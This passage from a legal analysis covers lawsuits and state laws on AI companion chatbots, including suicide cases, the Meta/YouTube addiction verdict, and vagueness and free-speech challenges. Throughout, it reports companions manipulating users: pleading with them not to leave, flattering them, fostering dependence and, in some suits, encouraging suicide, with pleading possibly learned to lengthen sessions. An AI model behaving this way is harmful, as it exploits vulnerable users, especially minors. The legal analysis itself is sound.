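At a hearing in July, the families' lawyers said they expected at least 50 suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, wrote that the litigation could last for years. Some cases are outside the group. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, while a state court handles a separate case over her death. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions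 about the same chatbot's design.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to consider addictive design in a case of this kind. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said that an addiction to social media that began in childhood had worsened her psychological problems. According to Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. They also found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her.

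On March 25 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused on June 9 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed on July 7, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

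The verdict suggests that using common features may not protect a company from liability. Kaley's lawyers focused on features that many platforms use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed with no end). But the jury's negligence findings covered design and operation in general, so they don't establish that either feature is unreasonable. The verdict also doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court may still reverse it.

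The lawyers chose those features partly because of Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. A companion's operator has a weaker claim to that protection because its own system writes the messages, so a companion case may be easier for plaintiffs to win in that respect. Courts have hardly tested this point for chatbots.

A lawsuit over an AI companion's plea for the user to stay may, in another respect, be harder to win than one over infinite scroll. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, so a lawyer can criticise it without criticising anyone's words. The companion's plea consists entirely of words, so its operator is more likely to persuade a court that the lawsuit is an attack on speech.

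The case shows that families can sue a company without proving that what it offers is a product. In 2023 Kuhl rejected strict product liability claims against the social media companies but let negligence claims go ahead. If Schulman agrees with OpenAI that ChatGPT is a service, the families could still pursue negligence claims.

### Why settlements don't set a standard

TikTok and Snap settled with Kaley before her trial began. Meta then settled the next Los Angeles case during jury selection on October 30, Law360 reported. Snap settled three days later, ending the second trial early, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

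A private settlement usually contains no finding that the company did anything wrong. The terms are often confidential, so competitors can't learn which safeguards, if any, the company promised. Even a published amount would reveal little about the standard of care, because it also reflects legal costs, bad publicity and the chance of losing. A regulator's consent order is more useful to other operators because its terms are usually public.

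Companies also choose which cases to settle, and they have most reason to pay when their internal documents look bad, so the cases that reach a jury may not be typical. Families have good reasons to accept a settlement, because a trial can take years and make them relive a child's death. But if every strong case settles, courts may never decide how a careful operator should respond when a user says goodbye.

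### How experts would establish the standard

With no accepted standard for how companions handle goodbyes, both sides would rely on expert witnesses. An engineer for the family could simulate thousands of goodbyes on the version the girl used, repeat them on a modified version, and report how many pleas the change eliminated, what it cost, and whether it made the companion worse in other ways. She would need the old model, so the family's lawyers should ask early for an order requiring the operator to preserve it.

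A child psychologist could testify about whether the remaining replies would pressure a 15-year-old, and someone who has worked on competing apps could describe what careful companies test before a release. The operator would call its own experts, who might say that the test conversations sound nothing like a real teenager's or that the modified companion seems cold.

Judges can exclude expert testimony if its method is unreliable. A score from a single AI judge would be easy to challenge, because another AI judge might score the same conversations very differently. The Harvard audit's method would be easier to defend, because it relied on two human readers who rarely disagreed.

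Experts can also cite an operator's own rules. OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers, and a family could use a breach of that rule as evidence of carelessness. But courts generally don't treat a company's internal policy as the legal standard, because doing so could leave a company with ambitious rules worse off than one with none.

### Proving what caused a suicide

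Even a family that proves carelessness must also prove that it caused the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation unless the defendant had a special duty to prevent it, as a hospital has towards a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son. Conway's ruling on foreseeable risk got her past the question of duty, but she would still have had to prove causation at trial.

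Causation was easier to prove against the tugboat owners than it is after a suicide involving an AI companion. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast, and four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast. After a suicide, nobody can ask the person what would have happened without the companion, and most people who use the same app don't harm themselves.

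The harm usually has other possible causes too. Sewell had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported that social media companies and the young people suing them have fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. Such evidence can be relevant if a plaintiff blames an app for her depression, though it may be painful and intrusive.

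A family doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, it is enough that the company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, which is what Kaley's jury found. The losses in *The T.J. Hooper* also had more than one cause. The barges leaked and their pumps failed, and Hand thought they would probably have survived the gale if they had been in good condition. He still held the tugs partly responsible, because a master shouldn't expose his barges to a danger just because sound ones would survive it. A chatbot operator that knows some of its users are fragile is in a similar position.

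Chat logs give these families evidence that plaintiffs in suicide cases rarely have. A jury can read what the companion wrote in the final minutes and see how the conversations changed over months. The logs are strongest as evidence when a chatbot encouraged the suicide or discouraged someone from getting help. They are weaker support for a claim based on the companion's pleas to stay, because a family would have to show that months of pleading led to isolation or lost sleep, and that this contributed to the death.

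A claim for failure to warn has a shorter chain of causation, because a parent can testify about what she would have done. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. The companies objected that she hadn't shown a habit of reading warnings or monitoring his technology. Conway ruled that she didn't have to allege such a habit at that stage, but the companies' lawyers could have asked her about it at a trial.

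## Can courts strike down such a standard as vague or as a limit on speech?

In a negligence case, a jury decides what care was reasonable after someone is hurt, and courts accept that uncertainty. When a legislature puts equally open-ended terms in a statute and attaches penalties, a company can argue that the statute is too vague to enforce or that it restricts speech. A general duty to take reasonable measures would probably survive the vagueness argument. The speech argument is a greater threat to companion laws because many of their rules concern what a chatbot may say. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a court challenge to a companion law, so the best guides are cases about data security, children's privacy and social media.

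### When a law is too vague

Under *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion on a California children's privacy law, a law can be void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so open-ended that it encourages officials to enforce it arbitrarily.

Courts apply the vagueness test more strictly to some laws than to others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, because mistakes have milder consequences. It also gave legislatures more room to regulate business, since a company can study a law in advance and ask the regulator what it means. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech, because people who can't tell what it forbids may stay silent to be safe. It is hard to tell how strictly courts would apply the test to companion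 laws, which impose civil penalties on businesses, because much of what these laws regulate is conversation.

Washington's rule against "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" is a good test case. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, objects that the bill doesn't define such terms. It predicts court disputes over tone, context and intent, and says operators would restrict harmless conversations to protect themselves.

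If a companion tells a 15-year-old every night that she is the most fascinating person it has ever met, few people would hesitate to call the praise excessive. "That's a brilliant essay" is harder to judge because Washington's clause, unlike California's, has no test for whether praise is out of proportion to its context. But Washington's law is easier to defend against a vagueness challenge because it covers only praise designed to foster attachment and requires operators to take only reasonable measures, so an operator can misjudge a single compliment without breaking the law.

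An operator's conduct also affects which arguments it can make. An "as-applied" challenge argues that a law is invalid in the challenger's own case. If a company's companion begged children every night to stay, the company generally can't win by pointing out that the law is unclear about mild compliments. A "facial" challenge attacks the law in general, usually before anyone has enforced it, and is harder to win.

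### What "reasonable" meant in data security

Data security is the closest precedent for an open-ended duty of care that regulators and companies defined over time. Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued, alleging that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls properly. Wyndham replied that the FTC Act bans "unfair" practices without mentioning security, and that the agency had never told companies which measures they needed.

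A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). The law only had to let Wyndham foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and the Act already called for weighing the likely harm to customers against the cost of preventing it. The court accepted that some cases would be close, but thought Wyndham had little reason to be surprised, at least after the second break-in. The FTC had published a guide in 2007 that described many of the precautions Wyndham was accused of lacking, and its complaints against other companies showed what it considered inadequate. The court let the FTC's case go ahead without deciding whether Wyndham's security was unlawful.

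In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a different appeals court ruled against the agency. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing company, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal data of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair practice, but they refused to enforce the order because it didn't identify any specific act that LabMD had to perform or stop. They imagined the FTC later accusing the company of leaving out some safeguard, and experts for each side disagreeing about whether it was required. A judge couldn't use the order to decide which expert was right, and could only settle the dispute by adding to the order.

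The two results are compatible because they concern different stages. A statute is written before any case and has to cover companies and technologies its drafters have never seen, but a court can apply its general words to one company's conduct after hearing both sides. An order comes at the end of a case, when the agency knows what went wrong and can specify the remedy. A state could therefore rely on the words "reasonable measures" to sue an operator that ignored months of complaints about companions pleading with users. If it won, it would need to ask for an order with more precise terms.

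The analogy to data security has limits. A firewall doesn't express anything, so neither court had to consider speech. Security specialists also had plenty of accepted practice to describe by 2008, while companion companies have no accepted practice for how a companion should respond when a user says goodbye. Colorado's list of factors could give companies some of the notice that the FTC's guide gave Wyndham.

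Connecticut's requirement to "meet or exceed industry standards" is more open to a vagueness challenge. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid several rates, and nobody could tell how far the locality extended. The Court said that a legislature may use a trade term if people in the trade know what it means. By that reasoning, "industry standards" is clear enough for subjects on which the industry has standards, but an operator could argue that the phrase gives it no notice of how its companion should respond when a user says "goodnight". Connecticut could respond that the Oklahoma law carried criminal penalties, and that a court can often save an unclear statute by reading it narrowly.

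### Why a court blocked California's ban on dark patterns

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, and the trade association NetChoice sued before the law took effect. One clause bars a company from using dark patterns to lead children into any action that it knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or well-being. On March 12, 2026, an appeals court upheld an order blocking this clause and four restrictions on the use of children's data.

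The Act defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially undermines a user's autonomy or choice, and the court didn't find fault with that definition. It objected to the Act's term for the harm, "materially detrimental", which Smith noted could include anything from financial exploitation to "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". A company with millions of young users could face liability whenever an official decided that one child's reaction was serious enough.

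This reasoning matters for companions because one that pleads with a child not to say goodnight is likely to cause just these harms, lost sleep and hurt feelings. A ban on companion replies "harmful to a child's well-being" would have the same problem. A clause against causing "inappropriate emotional dependence", a phrase Connecticut's law uses but doesn't define, might have it too, since one child may grow dependent on a companion that another finds boring. Colorado's Act is safer from a vagueness challenge because it concerns replies that *simulate* dependence, which a judge can look for in the transcript without predicting how a particular child will react.

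The court also rejected the phrase "best interests of children". Family courts use a similar standard in custody cases, but they apply it to one child, using a detailed record. A company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its product.

But the court lifted the order blocking the whole Act and a separate order against its age-estimation rule. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, so it had to show how the Act would affect every kind of business it covers, including ride-sharing and ticket sales, and compare the unconstitutional applications with the constitutional ones. It hadn't done so. The rulings are preliminary, because the court was deciding which claims were likely to succeed.

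EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could remove the vague phrases and keep the limits on data use and manipulation. It notes that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't contain those phrases. This is a fair reading of the decision, but better drafting won't prevent lawsuits. In November NetChoice sued Vermont too. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the association now calls the state's requirement of "proportionate" age assurance unclear and objects that the law has no safe harbour for a company that chooses one method over another.

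### Four replies to the vagueness complaint

Critics of companion laws often object to their broadest words. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* criticised a North Carolina bill in 2025 for giving chatbot platforms a "duty of loyalty" that case law doesn't define. It considered rules on virtual rewards much more reasonable, so its complaint is about drafting as well as regulation. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The uncertainty is worse when several states' laws apply at once, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* suggests that companies may end up following the strictest reading everywhere.

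States can point first to their lists of examples. Washington's and Oregon's laws both describe a companion that expresses loneliness when a user tries to leave, and research suggests that ordinary readers can recognise this. In the Harvard audit, two people who classified 1,200 farewells almost always agreed on which replies were manipulative. Such agreement doesn't settle the legal question of vagueness, but a company would struggle to argue that nobody can understand a category that two readers apply in the same way. Nobody has reported similar agreement on "excessive praise" or "flattery", and clearer examples elsewhere on the list don't clarify those terms.

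**Knowledge requirements** help only if it is clear what a company must know. California argued that its dark patterns clause applied only to companies with reason to know of the harm. Smith replied that this couldn't fix the clause, because the harm itself was undefined. Hawaii's restriction on unpredictable rewards meant to increase engagement avoids this problem, since an operator knows whether it randomised rewards such as badges, and why.

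**Agency rules** can add detail after a law passes. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court counted it in a law's favour that people could ask a regulator for clarification. Rules help less if they replace one open-ended phrase with a list of considerations, as Colorado's draft rules do for emotional dependence.

A **safe harbour** does the most to address vagueness, because a company that follows it doesn't need to know exactly where the legal line is. The Reason Foundation proposed one for Washington. An operator would have a defence if it disclosed that its chatbot was AI and had protocols for stopping the chatbot from claiming to be human and for responding to users who mention suicide. These steps are easy to check, but none of them concerns engagement. The defence would not cover violations of certain provisions. Unless the engagement rules are among those provisions, an operator could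 qualify even if its companion regularly pleaded with children to keep talking.

### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

Even if a standard is clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge, a court could still strike it down as a limit on speech. According to Smith, a court first asks whether the law affects protected expression, then whether it depends on the content of that expression, and then applies the matching level of scrutiny.

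FIRE, the free-speech group, argues that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because it protects the rights of the people involved. In its view, developers make expressive choices when they design the chatbot, and users choose their prompts to seek information or express ideas. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a similar emphasis on users' freedom to receive information. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that minors have that freedom too.

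On the other side, America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* raises the question of who is speaking when a chatbot talks. It contrasts a chatbot with a librarian, who wouldn't encourage a child to fall in love and then hide it from her parents. That is a good reason to regulate companions, but it doesn't show that their words fall outside the First Amendment, which protects much harmful speech. The judge declined to decide the question early in the *Garcia* case, and no higher court has settled it.

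The developer's speech claim looks weak when nobody intended the chatbot's plea. If a model learned to plead because pleading lengthened sessions, it's hard to identify a message that the company wanted to convey. The user's claim is generally stronger, since some adults want a possessive companion, but it weakens once she has said goodnight. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them mail, because nobody has a right to press ideas on an unwilling recipient at home. A state could argue that a goodbye is like a householder's notice. An operator could reply that "goodnight" isn't a formal demand and that the user opened the app herself.

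### A ban on words or a rule about design

If a court treats a companion's replies as speech, the level of scrutiny may decide the case. A law that applies to speech because of its topic or message is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, so the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't affect expression at all needs only a rational basis.

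New York's bans on a chatbot's personal opinions, flattery and emotional appeals are the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because an official has to read the message to know whether it breaks the law. *Hawaii Puts Chatbots In Check With New AI Safety Crackdown* (Hoodline, 2026) reports a similar objection to Hawaii's bill from a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Hawaii's clause on outputs that discourage a minor from leaving may be vulnerable even though it names no particular sentiment, because courts can also treat a law as content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose.

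Time limits and rules on stored memory and unpredictable badges apply whatever the companion says, so courts are more likely to review them under intermediate scrutiny. Washington's clause on presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship may also be easier to defend, because courts give advertising and sales talk less protection than other speech, and give misleading sales talk none.

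Gaps in the research would be a serious problem under strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies linked games with aggression but didn't prove that the games caused it. There is even less evidence on manipulative companions and minors. A state might do better to claim an interest in letting children end conversations, because the Harvard experiments directly measured whether people left. However, all the participants were adults.

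States will usually say that they are regulating design. The best support for this argument comes from the litigation over California's other children's law, SB 976, which restricts "addictive feeds", meaning feeds of posts personalised from a user's past behaviour. In September 2025 the same appeals court rejected most of NetChoice's challenge, finding that NetChoice hadn't shown that such feeds are expressive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it singled out particular information.

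Meta, TikTok and YouTube then sued on their own behalf. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules while their cases continued. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement, which can be expressive, when it removes posts about self-harm, but holds up "a mirror" to a teenager's own interests when it shows her cat videos because software predicts she will watch them.

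*The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026), by an adviser to Common Sense Media, presents the two appeal rulings as guidance for future drafters. The guidance fits companions imperfectly. A feed orders other people's posts, while a companion writes new sentences, so a rule about those sentences looks more like a rule about speech. But if an operator trained its model only to predict which reply would keep a user talking, Davila's reasoning might apply to the training. Oddly, a company that trains its chatbot on a written statement of values could then have a better free-speech claim than one that tunes purely for engagement.

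Courts may also strike down reporting duties. In 2024 the appeals court blocked the part of California's design code that made companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. It held that the reporting requirement regulated companies' speech because it made them give opinions on content. An operator could make the same argument against the risk assessments in California's SB 1119. A state could more easily defend a duty to report facts, such as how many of 3,000 simulated goodbyes the companion answered with a plea to stay.

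### Challenges so far

Nobody had reported a suit against a companion law by early December, but New York's S9051B seems the most likely first target. It takes effect on January 1, and according to Levy, a court could respond to violations by shutting a chatbot down or ordering data destroyed. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* that NetChoice is already suing the state over another law, the SAFE for Kids Act, which covers social media.

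A trade association that challenged S9051B as a whole would face the burden that defeated most of NetChoice's case in California. It would have to show how the law affects tutors, coding assistants and companions. The law's breadth, which business groups dislike, would make that harder. A single operator could bring a narrower case about its own chatbot, but the state might then ask for its training records and test results.

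Cases about other AI laws offer limited help. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on AI discrimination, claiming that the law left key terms undefined and would make its chatbot Grok promote the state's views (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Colorado replaced the law in May, so the court may never rule on those claims. In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, finding that the balance of hardships strongly favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

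Appeals courts have recently been more favorable to states on children's safety. In June the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's social media law for minors. In *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) attributes the decision to moral panic. A law on AI companions might benefit from the same mood, but banning particular sentences goes further than restricting who may open an account.

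### Safer wording and what it leaves out

Drafting a law to avoid one of the two constitutional objections makes it more open to the other. Naming the forbidden messages makes a law clearer but also more obviously about content. A general duty of care avoids naming messages but leaves operators less sure what to do.

| Drafting choice | How it lowers the risk | What the law then misses |
|---|---|---|
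| List specific behaviours | Gives clearer notice, though at a higher risk under the First Amendment | Tactics that nobody listed, such as "one more thing" |
| Require intent to prolong use | Excludes accidents and ordinary warmth | Pleas that a model learned without anyone intending them |
| Require reasonable measures instead of banning outputs | Leaves room for honest mistakes | Occasional pleas from an operator with good safeguards |
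| Regulate rewards, memory and time | Applies whatever the companion says | Everything the companion says during a permitted session |
| Protect only minors | Gives the state a stronger interest | Adults, including those in a crisis |
| Add a safe harbour tied to a published test | Tells operators exactly how to comply | Any failure that the test doesn't detect |
| Apply only after a user says she is leaving | Gives a clear trigger and protects an unwilling listener | Flattery, jealousy and endless questions earlier in the chat |

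The last choice seems the best starting point for a law on manipulative engagement. It covers the clearest cases, and a state can defend it without proving that companions cause dependence. A legislature could reduce the content problem further by regulating when the companion may write instead of what it may write. For example, it could allow one reply after a goodbye and then require silence until the user returns. That rule would stop repeated pleading, but the one permitted reply could still be "I'll be so lonely without you". To prevent that, the legislature would have to either forbid any reply, which many users would find cold, or restrict the words and defend that restriction in court.
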